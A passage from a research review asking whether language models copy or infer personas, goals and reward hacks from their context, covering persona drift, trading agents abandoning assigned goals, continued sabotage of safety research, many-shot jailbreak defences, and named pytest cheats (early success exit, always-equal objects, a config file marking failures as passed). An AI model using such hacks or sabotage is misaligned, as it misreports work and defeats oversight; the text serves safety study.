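Their remedy, split-softmax, makes every head attend more to the instruction by raising the instruction's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scaling down the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. When both methods reduced accuracy on a general-knowledge test by the same amount, split-softmax kept chatbots to their instructions at least as well as repeating the instruction before the user's messages. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repetition worked better later. The success of split-softmax fits dilution, but reduced copying could also explain it, because the method takes attention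 away from text that the model might copy.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied drift away from the default Assistant. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including jester, oracle and consultant. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different prompts. The researchers averaged each model's internal vectors over the answers that fitted each role, and separately over its ordinary answers. They defined the Assistant Axis as the ordinary average minus the average over all roles, so a reply's position along it measures how Assistant-like the model's internal state is.

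Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They had no system prompt, so the drift can't have come from an opening instruction losing its influence. Drift also differed greatly between subjects, even though all the conversations had the same turn limit.

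The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Technical questions and requests for checklists kept models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe their inner experience moved them away. This counts against any explanation in which drift simply builds up with length, although the users' messages also changed as the conversations went on. Some of the drift may just be models following instructions, because the messages that caused it included requests to write in a particular voice.

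One conversation began with an instruction for Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information. Qwen's position moved further from the Assistant when the user asked about the broker's background and moved back when the user asked for explanations of ordinary investing. Qwen had consistently given unethical advice earlier, but after enough explanations it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. If the fading of the opening instruction were the only cause, the position should have moved steadily back toward the Assistant. The movement in both directions fits inference, but also copying, because the explanations had filled the recent transcript with Assistant-like text.

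To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping, which replaces an internal vector h with

h + v × max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the vector's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the method adds 2v to a vector at position 3 and leaves a vector above 5 unchanged. Applying capping to a band of middle-to-late layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

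The evidence from long conversations consists of a few case studies. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, withdrew from other people and spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama's replies endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama's replies identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with others. This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour, but it doesn't show what moved the model along the axis, because a cap blocks movement from any source.

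### Drift in coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, found drift in coding work, where Lu's team had seen little. They took a real session of 9,643 steps in which Claude had worked as a coding agent, cut it at 12 points and gave the text before each cut to 23 models from ten organisations. They then asked each model questions unrelated to the task, such as which programming language was its favourite. A judge model gave 3 points to a typical Assistant answer, such as one disclaiming personal preferences, and 0 to a plainly stated preference, such as "Python".

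As a control, each model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler, so length alone can't explain the gap.

For Claude Sonnet 5, shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions lowered the score about as much as the real session did. The model could be copying a general register, but it could also be inferring a persona, since almost any coding session might suggest a frank colleague with opinions about programming languages.

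Length may still have contributed. Sonnet 5's gap was 0.68 points relative to an empty context but 0.20 relative to meaningless filler, so the filler itself may have lowered the score by almost half a point. This is the study's best sign of dilution, though there may have been no persona instruction to dilute, and long filler could affect a model in other ways.

Drift also began early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none after five steps, but the gap was 0.68 points after 25 steps and stayed at or below 1 for the first 1,500. A counter behaves much like this, because the first few examples change its predictions most. But in Sonnet 4.5 the gap was already 0.68 after a single message, although that estimate is uncertain (0.28 to 1.08). The message presumably came from the user, which would mean there was no assistant reply to copy. The model may instead have recognised the setting at once.

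Coding agents periodically replace old parts of a session with a summary (compaction). If drift comes from copying exact wording, removing that wording should reduce it. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the gap changed by only 0.03 points on average. But in the main session, the researchers measured again 100 steps after each compaction, and drift can appear within 25 steps, so new text could have restored the drift by then. Measuring immediately after compaction would test copying better.

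The size of the effect depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged across five judge models from 0.17 points to 0.12 points in the opposite direction. Simple measures of the text support the finding that something changed. When the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction, four Claude models gave median replies 2 to 8 times as long after the main session as after filler. Claude Opus 4.1's replies were almost 8 times as long, although its judged answers showed no drift. Its judged score after filler was only 0.88, which left little room for it to fall.

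Several differences between the studies could explain why Lu's team found so little drift in coding, and the choice of questions is a more likely explanation than conversation length. Lu's team measured models while they answered coding questions, which keep a model near the Assistant. Ding's team asked about the model's own tastes and experiences, and Lu's results suggest that such questions push models away from the Assistant. Length is an unlikely explanation because most of the drift that Ding's team measured appeared early.

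Who wrote the transcript may also matter. Lu's models had their own earlier replies in context, so copying would have kept them in their own Assistant register. All 23 of Ding's models had replies that Claude had written while working, so copying would have changed the register of most of the models. Ding and colleagues haven't tested whether each model drifts in sessions it wrote itself.

The two studies also measured different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's internal state back towards the Assistant end of the axis, its answers weren't judged to be more Assistant-like. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" also changed little in most models, and answers to factual questions essentially didn't change. The models drifted mainly in their willingness to express preferences and in the style of their answers, which is weaker evidence of a new character than Llama's response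 to the distressed user.

The gap varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, it was 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5 and close to zero in GPT-6. This is consistent with copying if training gives models priors of different strengths.

### Conversations between models

When two models talk with no human present, each model's replies become part of the other's context. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented the meaning of each reply as a list of 384 numbers so they could measure how far apart two replies were.

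When two copies of the same model talked to each other, their conversations began much like those of other pairs but ended in a region typical of that model, which the researchers call an attractor. The same thing happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places. If the models were copying patterns that arose by chance early in the conversation, the endpoints would vary more. Habits learned in training fit the results better, and these could emerge as the opening instructions lost influence.

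An earlier case looks even less like plain copying. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 report that over 90% of conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each instance replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner's. Plain copying would reproduce the same tone on average, so the increase needs another cause.

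When two different models talked to each other, their endpoints were 24% closer together on average than when each model talked to itself. To see which model had moved, the researchers placed each endpoint on a line from 0 (where the model ends up talking to itself) to 1 (where its partner ends up talking to itself). Claude 4.5 Haiku moved to 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano to 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano also picked up Haiku's tendency to comment on the conversation itself.

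Copying explains this exchange of style, and unequal priors could explain why some models moved more than others. The movement wasn't a simple blend, though, since the endpoints lay off the line by about 0.8 of its length. That could mean the pair had developed a style of its own, but much of the distance could equally be random, because two replies can differ in hundreds of directions.

Opinions did not follow the same pattern. Some models became more neutral, some GPT debaters moved towards the side they were meant to oppose, and Grok held its position. The system prompts assigned those positions, so it isn't surprising that they lasted longer than the models' original styles. But a model that had fully taken on its partner's character should also have taken on some of the partner's opinions.

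### Reminding the model who it is

If dilution is the main cause, repeating the persona near the end of the prompt should undo the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations where four models played students with ADHD. Every four turns, judges rated 18 symptoms from the student's conversation. Without intervention, the total score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54.

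Repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The model's rating rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals in which it received the full persona again, and fell by an average of 5.2 over the others. So repetition roughly halted the drift but didn't reverse it. The immediate effect was probably larger than these averages, because the repeated text was in the prompt for only one of the two student replies in each rated segment and was then removed.

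A third method slowed the decline by 87%. A monitoring model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, then wrote instructions about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. The method worked in practice, but it provides little evidence about the cause of drift, because the monitor used the same ratings that measured the outcome. Leins and colleagues found that sending a reminder only once drift appeared had no overall benefit over sending it on a fixed schedule.

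Ding's team tried a short "anchor" of about 78 tokens. It tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then shows one example of a terse reply to a request for a command. The researchers compared it with other short exchanges in Sonnet 5:

| Text inserted before the question | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchange about headings for notes | 1.90 |
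| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered summaries | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The exchanges about headings and conversions raised the score by about 0.4 points, even though they contain nothing about identity. Copying predicts some improvement from a recent example in a plain register. The anchor raised the score further, but that gain is less impressive because reading that it has no aesthetic preferences nearly gives a model the answer to a question about its favourite language. On output formats that the anchor didn't demonstrate, models complied 90% of the time when the context included the anchor, 89% when it included the exchange about conversions, and 82% when it included neither.

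The anchor still worked about 100 messages later, although simple dilution predicts that such a short text would soon lose its effect. A model may be able to retrieve an old instruction when a question makes it relevant. However, a reminder of the session's original goal did fade (the next section covers goal drift in agents).

Evidence about where to put the persona is mixed. *CONTEXTECHO* reports that a reminder in a recent user message worked somewhat better than one in the system prompt, which is consistent with both dilution and copying. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) considers agents whose persona is no longer in the system prompt but whose conversation history remains. It describes the system prompt as a particularly robust anchor and says that without it, a stable identity depends on later interaction. If agents return to their default identity despite a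 long history in character, copying that history can't be enough to sustain a persona.

Another approach is to edit the conversation history. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, distinguish dilution from "attention pollution", in which a model's early errors spread into later replies. Their system keeps lasting instructions intact at the start of the prompt and compresses many of the model's own replies, but leaves the user's wording alone. It improved answers by about one point on a ten-point scale. Compression gives the instructions a larger share of the text and also removes wording that the model could copy, so the improvement could come from less dilution or less copying. The section on defences compares these methods with those for other in-context effects.

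### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed a conversation's register while keeping what it implied about the speakers. To do that, researchers could take a therapy-like conversation in which a model drifted and rewrite every message in neutral language, preserving the events, opinions and advice. A reply such as "I'm here, always" might become "The assistant is available at any time". Another version would do the reverse, keeping the emotional register but changing the subject to a broken spreadsheet. Every version would have the same length and end with the same question. For a model that started with an assigned persona, the explanations predict different results:

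| Conversation before the final question | Dilution | Copying | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona fades | Reply takes on the emotional register | Reply fits the implied character |
| Same content in neutral language | Fades equally | Reply becomes neutral | Most of the effect remains |
| Emotional language about a spreadsheet | Fades equally | Reply takes on the emotional register | Effect shrinks |
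| Meaningless filler | Fades equally | No shift towards emotion | No new character |

The final question should be about something the conversation never mentioned, and the scoring should separate tone from substance. If a model advises a user to turn down a job in another city because nobody there would understand them, that advice suggests the model has taken on the persona of a possessive confidant, even if its tone is neutral. Rewriting the user's messages and the model's replies separately would show which of them cause the drift.

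The main difficulty is that register is evidence about a speaker, since warm people tend to write warmly. Neutral wording could therefore weaken inference about the speaker as well as copying. Readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment could describe the speaker in each version, and the researchers could keep only the pairs whose descriptions match. The transcripts of Lu's case studies are public, so a small version of the test could start with those.

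## Do agents copy goals and reward hacks, or work them out?

An agent acts through tools as well as words, so a change in its goal can show up in what it buys, sells or submits. Researchers can often score those actions directly, whereas measuring persona drift usually requires a judge. When an agent pursues a different goal or exploits a flaw in the scoring, it is harder to tell whether it is repeating actions already in its context or has worked out that doing so now brings more reward.

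### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested a simulated fund manager that traded one quarter at a time. Its goal was to cut carbon emissions in some runs and to seek profit in others, and each time it was under pressure to pursue the other goal. Each share suited only one of the goals. The pressure came from news articles and emails, none of which directly instructed the agent to change.

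The main score compares spending with and without this pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Negative results count as zero.

All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. The models may have preferred cutting emissions, or the messages about the environment may have been more persuasive. Telling the agent to treat the assigned goal as its "one and only goal" and ignore the other completely reduced drift significantly in every case.

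While designing the experiment, the researchers noticed that emails worked better when they appealed to the model's helpfulness, such as by describing what pension funds needed, than when they bluntly demanded a change. Counting doesn't obviously explain the difference, but the observation was informal.

Copying can also help an agent keep its goal. An agent that buys the right shares in its first few quarters fills its context with good examples, and can stick to its goal just by repeating them. Arike's team therefore also tested agents that had to stop doing what they had done before. They told each agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares.

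The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without emails or articles pressing for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought too few low-emission shares in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

Agents did worse at selling old shares than at buying new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right shares after its goal changed, but the longer the profit phase had been, the more of the wrong shares it kept. An agent that copied its earlier purchases would have kept buying the wrong shares, so Haiku must have responded to the change of goal. It may still have copied a habit of holding on to the shares it had already bought.

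### Distance, nonsense and borrowed transcripts

To find out why longer profit phases caused more drift, the researchers replaced the record of that phase with other material, then applied the outside pressure as before.

| What replaced the profit phase | What the agent could copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One long message repeating a single token | Almost nothing | Much less drift in nearly every case |
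| The real user messages, with nonsense replies | Nonsense | More drift as nonsense replies accumulated |
| Another model's transcript | That model's behaviour | Some movement towards that model's level of drift |

The long message put the original instruction as far back in the context as a real profit phase would have. Drift rose only slightly as the message got longer, so distance from the instruction can't explain most of the effect. The exception was Haiku's failure to sell, which remained about as common as before.

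The nonsense replies come close to a pure test of copying, because nothing in them suggests a goal, a character or a reason to prefer profit. The researchers replaced everything the agent had said and done in the profit phase, including its tool calls and their results, with a sentence of random strings. An agent that copied this sentence would call no tools, invest nothing and get the maximum drift score. With A = 10, a counter that would otherwise never write the sentence would write it 62% of the time after 16 such replies and 76% after 32.

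Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike's team calls the evidence only suggestive. The score also doesn't show whether an agent repeated the nonsense or got confused and bought nothing. Counting how many later replies contained the random strings would show which happened. Even if many did, the model might have inferred a simple task, "answer with this sentence", without inferring any goal.

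In the last version, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took over transcripts the other had produced. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did after its own transcripts, while Sonnet's purchases drifted for the first time. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and a large gap remained between the two models. Sonnet's transcripts may have helped because they contained better actions to copy, or because their reasoning restated the original goal.

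Arike's team concludes that pattern-matching is the main cause of goal drift. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that past behaviour in the context matters more than distance from the instruction. They don't show whether agents copied individual actions or inferred from them which goal applied. In most runs that combined a profit phase with outside pressure, GPT-4o mini's answer to a final question about its goal was something close to profit. This looks like an adopted goal, but the model could also have copied the answer from the many mentions of profit in its context.

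### Taking over from a weaker agent

Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested seven of them in the same simulation with profit as the goal and found essentially no drift over 30 quarters. When each model instead took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting generally identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

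The new agent inherits GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as its transcript, so this apparent copying may reflect investments it already holds. Menon's team scored drift by the share of money in the wrong investments, including those already held. Suppose an agent inherits shares bought with 40 equal quarterly budgets, all of them wrong for its goal. If it spends the next ten budgets correctly but sells nothing, and prices stay the same, its score is still 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. An agent that kept buying the wrong shares would score 1, so the two failures can get similar scores even though only the second repeats GPT-4o mini's purchases.

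In another test, the goal switched from cutting emissions to seeking profit after 32 quarters, and GPT-4o mini handed over to another model ten quarters after that. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the old ones, much like Haiku. So they were not copying GPT-4o mini's purchases, though they may have copied its failure to sell. Some may also have been unsure what the prompt required. After a takeover in the earlier pressure test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly stated that the budget included existing holdings.

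In a second simulation, agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. The system prompt told them to put insured patients first, and messages pressed them to go by medical need instead. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still departed noticeably from the system prompt's goal. The transcript again contained decisions that went against that goal, so a general tendency to copy should have caused problems here too. Menon's team thinks the simpler task made recovery easier. It may also have helped that an agent can re-sort a queue in one step, whereas correcting a portfolio takes many separate sales.

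Menon's team also ran the test without the weaker agent. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the team rewrote the system prompt at the start of the context to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Sonnet when it reasoned before acting.

Almost every run followed one goal throughout, which fits an agent that settles on a goal and acts on it. If the agent had copied each purchase separately, with some chance of following the new instruction instead, mixed runs should have been common. But an agent that copied its opening statement of purpose every quarter would be just as consistent. Deleting those statements while leaving the trades in place would test this explanation.

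Safety testers use a similar method to look for sabotage. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude models partly completed transcripts in which sabotage of safety research had already begun. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and other models in 0% to 4%. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. The models may have sabotaged research only in the first test because they were copying the transcript, but they may equally have inferred from it that the situation called for sabotage.

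### Where the first exploit comes from

The start of in-context reward hacking is harder to explain as copying. *COBALT* traces the idea of in-context reward hacking to Pan and colleagues and McKee-Reid and colleagues, who in 2024 studied models that repeatedly revise their work in response to feedback. In the self-refinement experiment, the model that wrote the essays also judged them.

By the tenth draft, the context may contain nine essays that increasingly exploit the judge's tastes, so copying could explain why the tenth does too. But the model can't have copied the first exploit from the context if there were none in it to begin with.

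The coding experiments in *COBALT* show a model's first exploits. The model wrote a program, received the result of one failed test and revised the program, up to eight times. The researchers had swapped the expected outputs of two tests for each problem, making both tests wrong. A correct program would fail them, and a program altered to pass them would usually fail the hidden tests that measured real success.

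All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse as they revised. For most of them, the largest drop came at the first revision, when the context held the problem, the model's own first attempt and a single piece of feedback. The researchers sorted the harmful changes into three main kinds:

| Change to the program | What the model did | What it could copy from the feedback |
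|---|---|---|
| Hard coding | Added a special case for the wrong test | The test's input and wrong output |
| Logic overfitting | Bent a general rule to fit the wrong test | Perhaps the output |
| Semantic drifting | Solved a different problem from the one set | Little |

An agent that writes a hard-coded line such as "if the input is 5, return 12" can copy both numbers from the feedback, but the idea of handling that input separately has to come from somewhere else. The first-exploit argument therefore applies to the strategy, and the agent may still copy some of the tokens that carry it out.

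It is also debatable whether all these changes are exploits. Semantic drifting was the most common kind in most models, accounting for 40% to 70% of the errors. A programmer who trusted the tests might also conclude from a failure that they had misread the problem. A model that does the same is inferring something about the task, and may do so without detecting that the scoring is flawed. Hard coding is better evidence of gaming, because a rule for one input is hardly a plausible interpretation of the problem, but it was relatively rare in most of the models.

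After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for programs that pass tests, the number of harmful changes rose from 61 to 196 in one small model and from 229 to 855 in another. In the second model, hard coding rose from 73 cases to 435. The first prompt was the same before and after training, so the difference must come from what the model had learned to do with feedback.

Later exploits are easier to explain by copying. A model usually revises its previous program instead of starting again, so a special case can survive because the model copies it forward. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate kept falling from one revision to the next, as we would expect if it were copying special cases forward. GPT-5, by contrast, often changed a program to satisfy a wrong test and then undid the change when it met a correct test, so it was following the latest feedback more than its own earlier code.

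A model can also find its first exploit by accident. If it writes several essays of slightly different lengths, a flawed judge may give the longest one the highest score. If the model then borrows most from its best-scoring draft, its essays could get longer without it inferring anything about what the judge rewards. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the exploit appears when feedback is absent or random. If it appears just as often, the model has not learned it from the scores.

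Programs that manipulate their own tests are harder to explain as accidents. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) analysed 103 coding sessions by Qwen3.5-27B, many of which set tests that no honest solution could pass. The model successfully cheated in 42. The sessions were drawn from an existing collection, so this isn't an estimate of how often the model cheats in general. Some sessions ran to 120 turns, so the model could have copied later attempts at cheating from its earlier ones, but not its first attempt.

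### Hacks that spread between coding agents

Once one agent has found an exploit, others may pick it up from shared code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) studied this with three ways of cheating the testing program pytest: ending the program early with a success signal, returning an object that compares as equal to any answer, and including a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. A submission counted as a hack only if it used one of these methods, passed pytest and failed a stricter check.

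The researchers first trained small open models until the models cheated regularly. They then showed a new agent 3, 5 or 10 of a cheating model's passing programs, labelled as having passed the automated grader, and asked it to solve a different problem.

The table shows how often four agents hacked after seeing programs from a model that favoured the configuration file. It also gives the pseudo-count prediction, n ÷ (n + A), with A set for each agent to match its result at three programs. The prediction assumes that every program shown contained a hack and that the agent would otherwise never use one.

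| Agent | 3 programs | 5 programs | 5, if counting | 10 programs | 10, if counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 64% | 85% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 79% | 77% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 25% | 14% | 41% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 16% | 23% | 17% | 37% |

Two agents responded to extra examples more strongly than the counter did, and two responded more weakly. The weaker responses don't rule out copying, because Hu's team didn't count a submission as a hack if it passed the stricter check. An agent can copy the configuration file into a program that also solves the problem and pass that check, so a capable model may copy more than its score suggests.

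Agents were also selective about what they copied. GPT-5.5 hacked less than 1% of the time, however many programs it saw. After three examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 69% of the time when the source favoured the configuration file, but only 21% when the source favoured ending the program early. Hu's team suggests that a configuration file looks like ordinary test equipment that a team might reuse, while a bare exit command has no obvious connection with the problem. Frequency alone wouldn't produce this difference, though the models may also have already been more willing to write one kind of file than the other.

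Agents also picked up hacks from plans written in plain language, which gave them no code to copy. Llama 3.3 70B never hacked after seeing programs that contained the configuration file, but after seeing a cheating model's written plan, it hacked on 16% of problems at the first attempt. This rules out token copying as the main route for Llama, but a plan is close to an instruction, so Llama may simply have followed it.

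Results from the control, an honest planner, limit how far the first-exploit argument applies. With no hack in the plan, 13 agents produced hacks on at most 1% of problems, even when they could revise their code after seeing test failures, so feedback alone rarely led to a first exploit here. The tests were correct and an honest solution could pass them, whereas in *COBALT* wrong tests pushed models towards damaging changes. Hu's team also counted only three methods of cheating, so they would have missed any other method an agent invented.

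Feedback had more effect on agents that had already seen hacks. After seeing three programs from the source that favoured the configuration file, GPT-5.5 hacked on under 1% of its first attempts. When its first attempt at a problem failed, it later hacked that problem about 15% of the time, rising to 25% after seeing ten programs. Its failed attempts were honest, so a predictor that only counted examples in its context should have become less likely to predict a hack. The agent seems instead to have remembered that it could hack, and done so when honest work failed.

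Part of this increase comes from having more attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked 1.8% of the time on first attempts after three programs. Over eight independent attempts at that rate, it would hack at least once about 13.5% of the time, close to the 12.8% measured after feedback. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 after ten programs gives about 3%, but the measured figure was 25%. But the problems in the feedback test were harder than average, because the agents had already failed them once.

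### Why a hack can grow without anyone understanding it

In a longer experiment, each agent's passing programs became the examples for the next agent in a chain. On hard problems, some chains kept producing hacks after the original cheating model no longer took part, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, hacks became more common at each step.

Hu and colleagues worked out when this should happen. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are hacks, and each new agent sees k of them. The chance that one of the k is a hack is about kx. Let q be the probability that an agent hacks after seeing exactly one, so hacks make up about kxq of its attempts. Only passing programs move on, and nearly all of those are honest solutions, which make up a share u of attempts. The next share of hacks is therefore about

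x × (k × q ÷ u)

Hacks spread if the factor k × q ÷ u is greater than 1 and die out if it is less than 1. With k = 5 and q = 0.1, the factor is 0.63 when agents solve 80% of problems honestly (u = 0.8), so hacks die out. If agents solve only 25% honestly, the factor is 2 and hacks double at each step.

This growth can happen without the agent understanding how it is scored. A copier that imitates one of its k examples at random has q = 1 ÷ k, so the factor is 1 ÷ u, which is above 1 whenever honest attempts sometimes fail. Hacks become more common because the grader removes failed honest programs and lets the hacks through.

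The comments in the code are harder to explain this way. In chains where Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed on the early-exit hack, the comments justified it more often and more persuasively at later steps. Code from the sixth agent led Qwen3-235B to hack 51% of the time after three examples, compared with 9% for code from the original source. The later programs also differed in other ways, often hiding the exit command inside normal-looking code. Selection can spread a persuasive comment, but some agent had to write it first, as with the first exploit.

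### A test that separates copying from working it out

Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking a transcript in which an agent exploits a flawed scorer several times, making several edited versions, and letting the agent continue from each.

| Version of the transcript | Copying exact wording | Copying the strategy | Inferring what the scorer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Exploit continues | Exploit continues | Exploit continues |
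| Exploits reworded, scores kept | Exploit stops | Exploit continues | Exploit continues |
| Exploits removed, signs of the flaw kept | No exploit | No exploit | New exploit appears |
| Exploits kept, but now with low scores | Exploit continues | Exploit continues | Exploit stops |

Rewording a hack means changing how it looks without changing how it works, for instance by renaming variables and rewriting the comments. When researchers remove a hack, they need to leave some other evidence of the flaw it exploited in the transcript. If they only replace each exploit with honest work and keep the high scores, the transcript will be evidence that honest work scores well, and an agent that infers incentives should behave honestly.

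Suppose an essay judge gives one point per 100 words regardless of quality, and the transcript contains sound, unpadded essays of 300, 500 and 400 words with scores of 3, 5 and 4. An agent that copies the best-scoring essay would write about 500 words. If the agent instead writes 900 words and fills the extra space with repetition, which none of the examples do, the better explanation is that it inferred that the judge rewards length. Repeating the test with the same essays but shuffled scores would show whether the agent would have written 900 words anyway.

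A simpler version for coding could use existing transcripts. The collection that Meek's team used labels the passages in which a model plans or carries out a hack. Researchers could restart each session just before the first such passage, and again just after the first completed hack. If the model cheated in 30% of restarts from the earlier point and 80% from the later one, the hack in the context would account for the extra 50 percentage points. Rewording that hack would show how much of the increase depended on its exact form.

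A session that ended in a hack may have been heading that way already, and the model's reasoning might mention a workaround long before any passage labelled as hacking. For comparison, researchers could insert a hack into sessions on the same problems in which the model considered cheating but declined, and see whether it then continues the hack.

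## Which defences work against copying, and which against inference?

An attack that works by copying depends on repeated text, so a defender can weaken it by rewording the openings that the examples share, changing the examples' format or shortening the context. Rewording does much less against inference, because a reworded biography still describes the same person. The defender then has to make the harmful character less likely before the model reads the examples, or change what the model infers from them.

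| Defence | If the model copies exact wording | If the model infers a character |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the openings the examples share | Large effect | Small effect |
| Cut hundreds of examples to ten | Large effect | Often a small effect |
| Add a few refusals | Small effect, in proportion to their number | Depends on what they imply about the speaker |
| Warn about the examples or explain them innocently | Almost no effect | Large effect |
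| Train the model to refuse | Each example counts for less (A rises) | The harmful character starts out less likely |

Anil and colleagues considered shortening the context undesirable because it makes a model less useful. It would also have done little against the Hitler biography, which worked with about six facts.

Copying and inference can each be enough to make a model adopt a persona or goal, so a failed defence doesn't show that the mechanism it targets is absent. A successful defence is more informative, provided it changes only one thing.

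### Twenty refusals and one warning

Anil and colleagues tested two ways of editing a prompt before Claude 2.0 answered it. The first put 20 other harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the attack. The second put a warning before the attack and a short reminder after it. With 205 harmful examples and no defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. The refusals reduced this to 54%, and the warning and reminder reduced it to 2%.

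Counting predicts the first result quite well. With 20 refusals added, 205 of 225 examples are harmful, or 91%. If the success rate falls in the same proportion, it drops from 61% to 56%. The pseudo-count formula gives similar answers if each refusal counts as one more observation against compliance. The table sets A to match the undefended rate of 61%, then adds the refusals to the denominator. It also shows how many refusals each version would need to reduce the success rate to 2%.

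| Version of counting | Success with 20 refusals | Refusals needed to reach 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Success proportional to the harmful share | 56% | About 6,000 |
| Copying one token (A = 131) | 58% | About 9,900 |
| Copying three tokens in a row (A = 37) | 48% | About 510 |
| Measured | 54% | |

The test used 256 questions, so each measured rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is too large to tell which version is best. The drop from 61% to 54% could be chance, but the refusals also helped slightly at the other prompt lengths, so they probably had a real effect.

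Inference can explain a small effect too, since 205 compliant answers outweigh 20 refusals as evidence about one speaker. The refusals also came first, far from the final question. Since order mattered in Dai and Patel's experiments, refusals placed last might have worked better.

The warning's effect is much harder to explain as counting examples. About 60 words before the attack told the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. Text after the attack reminded it to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles". Neither part contains an example of a refusal, but a model that only counted examples would have needed hundreds or thousands of them to change its behaviour as much.

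The warning may have worked without making the model reconsider who was speaking in the examples. Training links words such as "refuse" and "principles" with refusals, so the warning's wording alone may have made a refusal more likely. The warning also came just before the answer, where text may have more influence. It made the end of the prompt look less like the examples, so a copier that matches several preceding words would find fewer matches. A neutral sentence of the same length in the same place would control for position and format.

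The warning may work differently on newer models. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much it reduces a model's usefulness, for example by making the model refuse harmless requests.

Other interventions that barely change the counts have also had large effects. Labelling reckless advice as a negative example stopped it from affecting Gemini's other answers, and firmer instructions reduced goal drift in the simulated fund manager. Repeating a persona's description was less effective. It roughly halted persona drift but didn't reverse it. All of these may work as commands, so their success is clearer evidence against pure copying than for persona inference.

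### Training that makes attacks longer

A warning takes up space in every prompt, and an attacker may be able to argue against it. Training could make the model more resistant. Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during ordinary post-training, in supervised learning, where a model imitates good answers, and in reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, making harmful answers less likely, but did not reduce the exponent, so extra examples continued to help the attacker.

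The formula for the power law shows how much protection this gives. If the lower limit K is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the NLL down to a level L is

n = (C ÷ L)^(1 ÷ α)

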